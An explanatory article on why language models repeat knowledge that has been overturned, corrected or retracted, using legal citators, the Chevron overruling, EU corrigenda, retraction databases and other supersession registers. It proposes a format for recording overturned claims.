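# Keeping language models from relying on knowledge that has been overturned

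## What it means for knowledge to be overturned

Overturned knowledge is any claim, rule or recommendation that people once accepted but that has since been replaced, withdrawn, refuted or narrowed. It may have been true when it was written and later gone out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start and later corrected by a publisher. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to answer questions from an enormous body of text that contains both kinds. A model that presents an overturned claim as if it still held is making a stale claim.

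At the end of May 2025, Finnish and Dutch public broadcasters asked AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all named Francis. He had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists from 18 countries graded 2,709 responses. Outdated information was among the most common factual problems they found. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, and Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

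Those were the free products of mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but they still have this fault. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure.

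### Five kinds of overturning

The pope's case is the simplest. The world changed, and a statement that had been true for twelve years became false. The same happens with chancellors, football coaches and company owners, and anyone who wrote down the old answer at the time was correct.

Other claims were wrong all along. The French version of a 2002 European Union directive on working time in road transport said that records must be kept for "at least one year". The EU corrected this to two years in a corrigendum, a formal notice of correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, collected thousands of such cases, along with errata to the internet's technical standards. One of those standards gave an option number as 51 instead of 53, an error that a programmer could copy into working software. In science, a journal can withdraw a published paper by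 issuing a retraction.

Guidance changes when the body that issued it re-examines the evidence and recommends something else. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives three examples of standard medical advice that was later withdrawn or narrowed: vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, fixed-length antibiotic courses, and routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally.

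A legal rule ends when a court overrules it or a legislature repeals it. From 1984, American judges followed *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision that required them to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2024 the Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Norms, the shared standards of what is proper or acceptable, change too. English style guides once prescribed "he" for a person of unknown sex, and many now accept "they". Unlike the election of a pope or a court ruling, a change in norms usually has no date or public announcement, and for years some people follow the old standard while others follow the new one.

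### No longer true, or never true

How to handle an overturned claim depends on whether it was ever true. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowledge updating, where a fact has changed, from knowledge correction, where the model learned something inaccurate. They object that methods for changing what a model has learned treat both cases the same way, overwriting the old answer with the new one.

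When an update changes a fact, a model should keep the old answer with its dates rather than overwrite it, because people ask historical questions. The answer to "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023?" is still Scholz. When Yin and colleagues used a standard editing method to install Joe Biden as US president in GPT-J, an older model, it lost the connection between Donald Trump and the presidency.

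Corrections call for different treatment. The one-year period in the French directive was never correct, so it doesn't answer any historical question about the law. It is still worth recording, labelled as an error, because the original printing remains in circulation. As Gracia points out, a reader who checks a model's wrong answer against that printing will find the same mistake and take it for confirmation. A system with this record can explain the discrepancy.

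A rough test is to put a past date into the question and see whether the old answer becomes right. This works well for facts that change, such as who is chancellor, and for errors that were never true, such as misprints. It works less well elsewhere, because a statement often combines two claims. It will always be true that guidelines once recommended vitamin D and calcium to prevent fractures, but if better trials find no benefit in the patients concerned, the claim that the supplements prevent fractures was probably never true of them. Similarly, courts applied the *Chevron* rule for forty years, so a historian asking how a judge in 2010 would have treated an agency's reading of a statute needs the old rule. Yet the 2024 decision held that this deference was incompatible with a 1946 statute, so in the Court's present view the doctrine was a mistake from the beginning. With norms, people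 may disagree about whether an older standard was ever right, even when the record shows that it was once widely accepted.

A journal can retract a paper whose findings are correct. Gracia examined the stated reasons for retracting about 12,650 papers. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. They also cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a copied result can still be true. Many notices give several reasons, so these groups overlap. A retracted paper no longer counts as support for a claim, but whether the claim is overturned depends on the reason for the retraction and on the other evidence.

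### A fact as an answer with dates

The difference is easier to handle with a little notation. Let *a(t)* stand for the right answer to a question at time *t*. Then a fact is an answer *h* that holds over an interval:

*a(t) = h* for *start ≤ t < end*

A fact's validity interval is the time from when it becomes true to when it stops being true. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines facts this way, as a series of office holders, each with a start and an end. The interval includes its start but not its end, so when one holder directly follows another, every moment has exactly one answer.

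Take the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" Keir Starmer took office on 5 July 2024. On 20 July 2026 Starmer resigned and the king appointed Andy Burnham, as Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, reported. That gives:

*a(t)* = Starmer for 5 July 2024 ≤ *t* < 20 July 2026

*a(t)* = Burnham for 20 July 2026 ≤ *t*, with no end date yet

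The as-of date is the date for which somebody wants the answer. The right answer to the same question is Starmer if the as-of date is 1 June 2026 and Burnham if it is 1 December 2026. A person assumes today's date without thinking, but a model can do so only if its input indicates the date. A model that names Starmer for December 2026 is giving an answer that used to be right (stale recall), whereas one that names somebody who never held the office is making the answer up (confabulation).

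A statement's validity interval is different from its date of publication. A 2025 newspaper article that calls Starmer prime minister is accurate for 2025, but a reader cannot tell from its age alone whether the statement still holds. The EU first printed one year as the figure for drivers' records and later corrected it to two. Two years is the right reading of the original provision, so "one year" has no validity interval.

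### Rules that lose only part of their ground

Knowledge is often overturned only in part. The change in beta-blocker advice concerns patients whose ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, is still normal after a heart attack. The drugs remain standard treatment for patients whose hearts pump weakly. A model that still recommends them to every heart attack patient is out of date, but one that has learned only the headline "beta-blockers no longer recommended" may give bad advice to the patients who need them most.

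For rules and recommendations, the answer depends on circumstances as well as time, so *a(t)* becomes *a(t, c)*, where *c* describes the case at hand. Old medical advice can expire for one group of patients and still apply to another. The answer can also depend on place. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. When only one nation changes its rule, the old version is out of date only there.

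*Loper Bright* overturned only part of the earlier law. The Court discarded the *Chevron* method but said it was not calling into question the earlier cases decided by that method. A lawyer can no longer argue from *Chevron* itself but can still rely on, for example, a 1995 decision that used it to uphold a regulation.

Sometimes only one word changes. Read literally, the misprinted Italian version of the EU's database directive required investment in obtaining, verifying *and* presenting a database's contents to earn legal protection. The correction replaced *and* with *or*, since any one of the three kinds of investment is enough. The rest of the directive stands as printed, so marking the whole document as wrong would mostly discard correct text.

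### Where a model gets a claim

A model can draw a claim from three places, and each can become outdated independently of the others. The first is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Anything the model can state without outside information comes from its weights. Claims in the weights aren't stored as separate, dated entries, so nobody can delete one the way an editor would cut a line from an encyclopedia.

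In retrieval, software around the model searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The results may include today's news or a BBC article from 2006. Many assistants also keep notes about earlier sessions and add them to the input of later ones. A note that a user's company runs version 2 of some program will stay in the file after the company has moved to version 3, unless someone or something updates it.

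A model's training cutoff is the latest date from which its training data comes. In January 2026, WIRED listed several cutoffs in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT 5.1 had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, more than fifteen months before the article. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but its "reliable" cutoff was January 2025. One likely reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the training data has less about the last months before a cutoff.

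Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied that it had not happened. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question and got the correct answer. The model is unlikely to have been retrained in that time. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the answer changed because ChatGPT ran a web search the second time. Searching takes time and computing power, so automatic routing decides which questions need it, and the model answers the rest from its weights.

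### Why retraining is not enough

Retraining a model on newer text moves its cutoff forward. This will usually update the model on a change as heavily reported as a new pope, but it will be out of date again after the next change. Any model whose data ended in June 2026 has Starmer as prime minister, however good it is. Ahmed and colleagues note that medical guidance can also change faster than developers retrain.

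A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data extends past the change. Elbadry and colleagues tested Llama-2, whose training data ends in September 2022. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it answered Toshiba, though the owner by then was Sharp. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, whom the club had dismissed in December 2020.

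One problem is that new training data is mostly old text. Gracia searched EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law used for training, for 2,082 passages that the EU had corrected and whose original and corrected wording the search could tell apart. The error was still there in 1,989 of them, or 95.5%. Correcting the official source would not fix every copy, because of the 124 corrected errors that Gracia found repeated on the open web, 113 were on sites the EU does not run. A widely used collection of scientific papers contained roughly 12,200 that journals had retracted, and for 79% of these the collection contained no mention of the retraction. An AI model did nearly all of the reading and classifying behind these figures, and a law student checked only a selection of examples, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the pattern is too lopsided for this to matter much.

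Whether these datasets cause wrong answers is less certain. Gracia expected a model trained on the legal data to favour the uncorrected wording more than the general model it was built from, but it did not. Still, when five models answered 59 questions about serious corrected errors without any documents, they gave the erroneous version in 45% of the answers that committed to either version. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

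Models can also miss corrections that were widely reported. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models identified only 12% to 18% of high-profile retracted articles as retracted. They wrongly flagged about 0.1% of sound articles, so they had learned something about the retractions, but in most cases they failed to connect it to the article in question.

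Gracia also showed the five models the published and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applies. They picked the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than chance, and naming the law made no difference. Gracia then labelled each passage "original text" or "corrigendum" and added its date. With these labels, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%. The labels were in the prompt, and Gracia did not test whether they would also help if developers put them into training data.

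## How lawyers check whether a case is still good law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges' past decisions are part of the law. When a higher court has settled a question, lower courts must give the same answer, so lawyers build their arguments from earlier cases. A case is still good law if a lawyer can rely on it for the point in question. That depends on what later courts and legislatures have done, which the text of the decision doesn't show. The text of *Chevron*, the 1984 ruling on deference to federal agencies, is the same today as it was before the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

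A citator is a service that lists every later source citing a legal authority and labels how each one treated it. Ogden's *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* traces American attempts at one back to the early nineteenth century. The version that lasted began in 1873, when Frank Shepard started selling Shepard's Adhesive Annotations, which were gummed, perforated sheets of citations. Lawyers tore off the right piece and pasted it beside the decision in their bound volume of cases, so that anyone who later turned to that page could see which newer decisions had cited it.

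By the early twentieth century the company had moved the citations into separate maroon volumes. These held long columns of numbers, with a letter or two in front of an entry to show how the later case had treated the earlier one, such as *o* for overruled. Each volume was complete only to its publication date, so the company issued supplements, and a careful lawyer checked them all. Lawyers still call this Shepardizing. LexisNexis put Shepard's online in 1999. Its main rival, KeyCite, also dates from the 1990s and is part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, and Bloomberg Law has a citator named BCite. On screen, a coloured symbol appears next to a case's name, and a plain English description of the treatment appears next to each later case that cites it.

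### What the labels mean

Negative treatment is the general term for a later decision overruling, limiting, criticising or declining to follow an earlier one. These treatments have very different effects on the earlier case.

| Label | What happened | What is left of the earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | A higher court heard an appeal in the same lawsuit and decided the other way | The lower court's judgment no longer stands |
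| Vacated | A court cancelled the judgment, often so that the lower court could decide again | The judgment has no force, though the new one may come out the same way |
| Overruled | In a different lawsuit, a court with the power to do so declared that others should stop following the decision | It is no longer good law on that point |
| Abrogated by statute | A legislature changed the rule that the decision had applied | The old rule does not govern cases under the new statute |
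| Distinguished | A court found the facts or the law too different for the decision to apply | It still binds wherever it fits |
| Criticised | A court or judge attacked the reasoning without ending its authority | It still binds the courts it bound before |
| Not followed | A court that was free to choose adopted another rule | It still binds in its own jurisdiction |

*Chevron* and *Loper Bright* provide several examples. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency, and two years later the Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Chevron*. In 2022 the same appeals court relied on *Chevron* to uphold a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in *Loper Bright* and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the rule without deferring to the agency. It did not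 decide whether the rule was lawful.

Congress can end a rule without any court acting. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* that a worker had to challenge discriminatory pay within 180 days of the employer's original decision about it. Two years later Congress amended the law so that each new paycheck affected by that decision starts a new filing period.

Publishers group the labels by colour, but their wording differs. The legal publisher vLex gives its red "warning" symbol to cases that a court or legislature has overruled, vacated, disavowed, reversed, abrogated or superseded. It uses orange for criticism, disagreement and refusals to follow or extend a case. CEB's *Citator Definitions* (2019), written for California lawyers, divides the labels in roughly the same way but uses "warning" for the milder group. The label "distinguished" often does not count against a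 case. LexisNexis' *Case Treatment Annotations*, a key to the labels of a Canadian citator, defines it as a finding that the cited case is inapplicable "due to a difference in fact or law".

### Checking *Chevron* step by step

Suppose a lawyer in December 2026 wants to cite *Chevron*. The case arose from the Clean Air Act, which required a permit to build or substantially change a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise much. The Supreme Court upheld this policy and laid down its rule of deference in the same opinion. The lawyer might therefore need the narrow ruling about factories or the broad one about judges deferring to agencies.

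The University of San Diego's guide to KeyCite begins with a case's direct history, which is the record of what happened to that lawsuit on appeal. The direct history of *Chevron* shows no problem, because the Supreme Court reversed the court below and no higher court exists to reverse the Supreme Court. A lawyer who checked only the direct history would cite the case with confidence.

The lawyer next checks the citing references, which are all the later sources that mention the case. *Chevron* has many thousands, including journal articles, and most of them don't undermine it. The lawyer can narrow the list by type of source or by headnote (an editor's short summary of one point of law in the opinion), or open a tab that shows only negative treatment. That tab lists *Loper Bright* and labels it as having overruled *Chevron*.

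A red flag marks the most serious category, which in CEB's wording means that a case is no longer good "on at least one point of law". The flag does not show which point. The San Diego guide tells researchers to find that out, and not to use the case if a court has overturned it on the point they need.

The last step is to read the later decision. Vanderbilt University's research guide says this is essential because the court may have treated the case negatively on a different issue from the one the lawyer wants to cite it for. The red flag on *Chevron*, for example, doesn't distinguish between its rule of deference, which *Loper Bright* overruled, and its ruling on the Clean Air Act, which the Court expressly left standing along with other earlier rulings. A lawyer can no longer cite *Chevron* for deference, but can still cite it for treating a plant as a single source, with a note that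 the Court has overruled it on another point.

What the lawyer has learned would fit in a supersession record, an entry that gives the overturned claim, what overturned it, from what date and how far:

- **Claim:** judges must accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute
- **Overturned by:** *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*
- **From:** 28 June 2024
- **How far:** the method of deference only; earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful still stand

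The *Chevron* rule therefore has a validity interval of 25 June 1984 ≤ *t* < 28 June 2024. The as-of date *t* is the date of the ruling, though it is easy to use the date of the events by mistake. When the Supreme Court applies a new rule to the parties in a civil case, other courts must apply it to every case still open, even if the events in those cases happened before the rule changed. A judge who rules in 2026 on a regulation from 2020 therefore uses *Loper Bright*. A new statute, by contrast, normally governs only what happens after it takes effect.

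### Who may overrule

A court can overrule its own decisions and those of courts below it. The Supreme Court can therefore overrule any federal precedent. A federal appeals court can normally overrule its own decisions only when it sits as a full court, not in the usual panel of three judges. A Supreme Court precedent is still binding even if a trial court harshly criticizes it.

Sometimes the Supreme Court seems to have rejected a precedent but has never overruled it. If that precedent directly controls a case, lower courts must still follow it and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court, as the Court explained in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). In 1985 the Court had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. Over the next decade its decisions in other cases undercut the reasoning behind the ban, and the city asked a trial court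 to lift it. The trial court refused because the 1985 decision still bound it, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court then overruled the 1985 decision, but said the lower courts had been right to follow it until then.

The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016. That year Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote an opinion arguing that it was time to reconsider the rule. It remained binding, so the appeals court still applied it to the herring boats in 2022. A chatbot that told a lawyer in 2023 that *Chevron* was dead would have given bad advice, even though the Supreme Court overruled it the next year. Declaring a rule overturned too early is a mistake, and so is relying on it too late. In law the two mistakes are easy to tell apart because only certain courts can end a rule.

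Some newer citators build this hierarchy into their software. Midpage's AI-based citator analyses treatment only in citations it classes as authoritative, such as a court's citations of its own earlier decisions. It records citations from lower courts and other jurisdictions but does not label them. This makes sense for finding overrulings, but it gives lawyers less early warning, because an attack like Gorsuch's, by a lower-court judge on a Supreme Court precedent, would get no label.

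### How often the labels are wrong

In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer published a test of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, three services that label how later cases treat the earlier cases they cite. Hellyer collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative, then read the opinions to decide the correct label. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

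In a review of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kristina Niedringhaus reports that all three services found negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. Part of the disagreement came from false alarms, which waste a lawyer's time but do little other damage. The outright omissions tended to involve unpublished opinions, which usually carry less weight as precedent.

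The mislabelled cases are more worrying, because a lawyer who sees a mild label may not read on. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each service labelled at least one of them as something other than overruled, and one service got three of the four wrong. Hellyer also found that one wrong label could carry over to further citing relationships.

Hellyer's sample could not include negative treatments that all three services had missed, so the true share of misses may be higher. Most citations are harmless, though, so a third of *negative* relationships is a much smaller share of everything a citator has to label. The services may also have improved since 2018. A comparison that LexisNexis published in 2026 does not show whether they have, because it counted symbols and not how many of them were wrong. Shepard's put some indicator on 98.7% of 1,000 cases,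 while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. But Shepard's also marks positive treatment, so a case with no KeyCite flag may be one that no court has treated negatively.

### Language models as citator editors

American courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and the large publishers pay lawyers to read them. A language model could read them far more cheaply. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, is trying to build an open citator with language models.

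*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a first experiment that mixed 149 Supreme Court opinions that the Court had later overruled with a random sample of others, at a ratio of about 15 to 100. Software first located each mention of the earlier case, including short forms such as "*id.*, at 508". The model then received the six sentences on either side of the mention, with a note identifying whether they came from the majority opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. The note matters because a dissenting judge's statement that a precedent is no longer good law has no legal effect.

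Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of real overrulings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right:

*recall = found ÷ (found + missed)*

*precision = found ÷ (found + false alarms)*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90%, and Mistral Large the only one with precision above 80%. Gao also reports that Claude's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was above 80%. These figures imply that between two-thirds and four-fifths of Claude's flags were right.

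In real use that proportion would fall sharply, because overrulings are rare. Claude's figures imply false alarms on roughly 5% of the harmless cases. If one citation in a thousand marks an overruling, a model with that error rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each real overruling it found. A person would have to check all of them, though that is still much less reading than a thousand citations.

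In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models without helping them find the relevant passage. They gave models the full text of Supreme Court decisions, typically about 17,600 words long, and asked which earlier case or cases each one had overruled. The 236 pairs of cases all involved overrulings that a majority of the Court had stated explicitly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer for 73%, GPT-5 for 71% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 33%. Two other models were close to zero.

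Some wrong answers were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and one model named only the more recent one. In other wrong answers, the model named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. One model said that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case that does not appear in the opinion.

The models did worse on older overrulings. GPT-5 was right on 82% of those since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got 6 right, but its accuracy was also lower in the middle group, which has 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little nineteenth-century legal writing, though they did not test this.

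An easier question was whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, given the text. The correct answer was always "true". GPT-5 answered "true" 75% of the time and "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" only 42% of the time and otherwise usually answered "unknown", although it had been able to name the overruled case far more often. When the researchers swapped the two cases, so that an older decision would have had to overrule a newer one, both models correctly answered "false" every time, but they could have done so from the dates alone.

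A working citator also has to sort the milder treatments. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested language models on this using 239 of Hellyer's citing relationships, excluding those on which he thought reasonable experts could disagree. When the 16 detailed labels were sorted into five groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable group for 79% of the relationships. GPT-5-mini did best when choosing from the 16 detailed labels, at 68%.

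Those scores look less impressive beside a simple guess. Of the 239 relationships, 156 belonged to the "limited or distinguished" group, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. The results for each group are more informative. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's:

| Group | True cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Criticised or questioned | 49 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
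| Invalidated | 30 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The "invalidated" row matters most because it covers the 30 cases that a court had overruled or reversed. The model found 21 of them and missed 9, for a recall of 0.70. It flagged 25 cases in total, so 4 were false alarms and its precision was 0.84. A lawyer can rule out a false alarm by reading the case, but each miss is an overruled or reversed case that the model gave a milder label. With only 30 cases, the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 83%.

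To reflect such differences, Demir and Canbaz also scored errors by severity, on a scale from 5 for invalidated to 1 for neutral. Calling an overruled case neutral is an error of 4 points, while calling it criticised is an error of 1 point. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average.

Some of the errors are debatable. In 1990 a bankruptcy court in Illinois declined to follow a 1984 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, complaining of its "unintended and inequitable results". Hellyer labelled this "not followed", while a model labelled it "criticised or questioned". Both labels describe what the court did. Another error was a plain misreading. A court had cited *Kail v. Heckler* while correcting a claimant who read it too broadly, and the model interpreted this as the court narrowing *Kail* itself.

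The model's 21% error rate is lower than the one-third that Hellyer found for Shepard's and KeyCite, but this doesn't show that the model is better than the editors. The editors had to find the negative treatments among all the citations in all new decisions, while the model received pairs that somebody had already picked out. Demir and Canbaz also contradict themselves about how much text the models saw, writing in one passage that it was selected paragraphs and in another that it was the full opinion. All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

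### The state of the open citator

Free Law Project has been building a larger test, which *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes. Its volunteers are law librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks. At least two of them read each case, and a third decides when they disagree. By September 2025 they had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases containing over 7,600 citations, and close to 4,000 of those citations had final labels. Citations are labelled "ambiguous" when the experts cannot agree. The citator will also label a citation "unverifiable" when the model is not confident or lacks solid evidence for its answer. Hellyer's results suggest why this is useful, since much of the trouble in that study came from labels that looked certain but were wrong.

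Free Law Project said in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) that it would complete and launch the citator in 2026. Its *CourtListener Librarian Guide*, which covers features added as late as May 2026, lists no citator among the site's research, alert or case-law tools. The guide does list a search for every opinion that cites a given case and an alert for new ones. These find the opinions a citator would need, but don't label how each one treats the cited case. As the legal software company Vaquill points out, CourtListener shows which opinions cite *Chevron*, but the reader has to open *Loper Bright* to learn that it overruled *Chevron*.

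Commercial products have moved faster. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the legal software company Filevine launched an AI citator in September 2026, and that its chief executive said the tool performs at least as well as Shepard's and KeyCite. This is the company's own claim, but outsiders could test it with an open set of expert labels like Free Law Project's.

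### What the method depends on

Citators work as well as they do because somebody has the authority to end a legal rule. Few other fields have an equivalent of the Supreme Court. A medical body can withdraw its own recommendation, and a journal can retract a paper it published. But when a large trial contradicts an earlier one, nobody can overrule the earlier finding, and researchers may argue about it for years. No institution decides when a norm has changed, either.

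Courts also name the cases they overrule, usually with a full citation that software can find. Sometimes they overrule a case without saying so, and citators label this "implied overruling". Scientists cite earlier work too, and in 1960 Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index, partly on the model of Shepard's. It lists which papers cite which, but not whether the later paper confirmed or refuted the earlier one. Everyday facts don't have even a list like this. For example, a news report that a prime minister has resigned does not cite the many web pages it makes out of date.

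Labelling cases requires editors, and lawyers pay for their work because they have a professional duty to check whether a case is still good law. Niedringhaus writes that professors and judges warn students and lawyers that skipping the citator can lead to a scolding from a judge, disciplinary action or a malpractice claim. Courts have enforced a closely related duty against users of AI. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, most of them about people representing themselves. Searching for an invented case is enough to expose it, but *Chevron* would pass that test because it exists and says what a chatbot would claim it says. Only a check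 of its later treatment reveals that it has been overruled.

Doctors, engineers and journalists also have to keep up with their fields, but nobody expects them to look up the later history of a study or standard every time they rely on it. They would also have nowhere to find that history for most of what they rely on.

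## Recording what has been overturned outside the law

Some fields outside the law keep registers of what they have withdrawn, corrected or replaced, and these registers can supply much of the information needed for a supersession record.

### Six registers

The Retraction Watch database is the largest list of retracted papers. Journals decide what to retract, and the database's staff collect the notices. Crossref, where publishers register their papers, bought the database in 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's guide to the data, *Retraction Watch*, the staff update the file every working day, and anyone can download it or query it with a program. Each row identifies the paper and the notice, with both dates and reasons taken from a fixed list.

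When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref, and the database held 43,000. The two sources together covered about 50,000 retractions, according to *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), a notice from EASE, an association of science editors. The database was therefore missing roughly 7,000 that publishers had reported. It lists papers, not individual claims, so someone still has to read a paper to find out which statements have lost their support.

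The EU prints corrigenda in its Official Journal. Its legal website, EUR-Lex, merges them with later amendments into consolidated texts, which show the rules that apply on a given date. According to EUR-Lex, the date at the top of each version is the day its latest amendment starts to apply. Each version runs until the next begins, so a program can work out validity intervals from the list of versions. However, EUR-Lex does not consolidate some acts by default, typically those on the day-to-day management of agriculture, according to its *Consolidation methodology*. It also holds back minor corrections until the next consolidation. Consolidated texts have no legal effect, so a record should cite the Official Journal. Software can read the corrigenda fairly well. Gracia extracted 5,673 corrections from them, nearly all with the wording before and after, although the program found only 27 of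 30 in a test.

Internet standards appear as numbered documents called RFCs, which never change after publication. When a new RFC replaces an old one, its header carries the word "Obsoletes" and the old number, while "Updates" means that it amends the old one. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard for how browsers and web servers exchange requests, obsoletes RFC 7231 from 2014. The RFC Editor, which publishes the series, provides these links and a list of errata in machine-readable form. Reviewers mark an erratum "Verified" once they accept it. One verified erratum changes "larger" to "smaller" in a rule about how much data a computer may send at the start of a connection. Gracia discovered that a migration in 2019 changed the last-update date on many errata, so those dates should be used with care. A standard that engineers have stopped using may have no notice saying so.

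The body that issues a clinical guideline decides when to replace it and usually says so in ordinary prose. NICE writes guidance for England's health service. Its *Update information* (2020) lists six documents that its guideline on heart attacks and unstable angina updated, and a seventh that the guideline incorporated unchanged. Software that marked all seven as overturned would discard advice that still held. Review dates can also mislead. NICE gives the guideline's last review as 27 March 2026, but the decision it describes was about genetic testing for one anti-clotting drug.

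Guidelines do not always name the versions they replace. Guan, Jin and colleagues (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026) used a language model to search more than 23,000 articles for citations of earlier versions. It found at least one for 2,920 guidelines, and a further search for similar articles raised the total to 3,411. These yielded only 721 usable differences between an old version and a current one, partly because the researchers needed the full text of both.

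Software developers deprecate a feature to announce that they plan to remove it, often adding a warning that appears when a program uses it. Python's developers deprecated *distutils*, a tool for packaging programs, in version 3.10 in 2021 and removed it in version 3.12 in 2023. The right advice therefore depends on the version a person has installed as well as the date. Many small projects stop receiving updates without any announcement.

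Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, records start and end dates for office holders, and programs can query it directly. Its editors label a statement "deprecated" only if it is wrong. When a prime minister leaves office, the statement that they held it stays in the database as correct, with an end date added, which is how a changed fact should be recorded. A missing end date is ambiguous, because the person may still hold the office or no volunteer may have entered the date.

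### What goes into a record

A usable record has eight fields: the claim, its source, what overturned it, the effective date, the scope, the kind of overturning, the authority and the confidence. The claim should be a single statement, because a document is often only partly wrong. The scope covers how much of the claim was overturned, and for which places and groups of people.

The effective date is the day the old claim stopped applying, which can be long after the change is announced. The EU published its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2016, but the directive it replaced stayed in force until 25 May 2018. A correction applies from the date the original claim was made.

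Two examples show how the fields work. The first is a paper *Nature* published in March 2023, which reported that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. The journal retracted it that November. The second is the misprint in the French version of the EU's directive on working time in road transport.

| Field | Retracted paper | Corrected rule |
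|---|---|---|
| Claim | The compound is a superconductor at about 21 °C and 10,000 times atmospheric pressure | Records of drivers' working time must be kept for at least one year |
| Source | The *Nature* paper of 8 March 2023 | Directive 2002/15/EC, Article 9(b), as first printed in French |
| Overturned by | *Nature*'s retraction notice | A corrigendum changing one year to two |
| Effective date | 7 November 2023 | 23 March 2002, when the directive itself took effect |
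| Scope | The whole paper | The length of the period, in the French version only |
| Kind | Source withdrawn | Error corrected; the claim was never right |
| Authority | *Nature*, as publisher | The EU, through its Official Journal |
| Confidence | High that the paper no longer counts as evidence; high, on other grounds, that the claim is false | High |

The second part of the paper's confidence entry rests on the work of other laboratories, which made similar material and found no superconductivity.

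The reason for a retraction should come from the notice, not from a model's memory. *Nature*'s notice states that the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials" and raises concerns about its measurements and data processing. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* compares this with an explanation by Google's Gemma 3, which cited data fabrication. The passages it quotes from the notice do not allege fabrication.

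### Beta-blockers, a guideline that was narrowed

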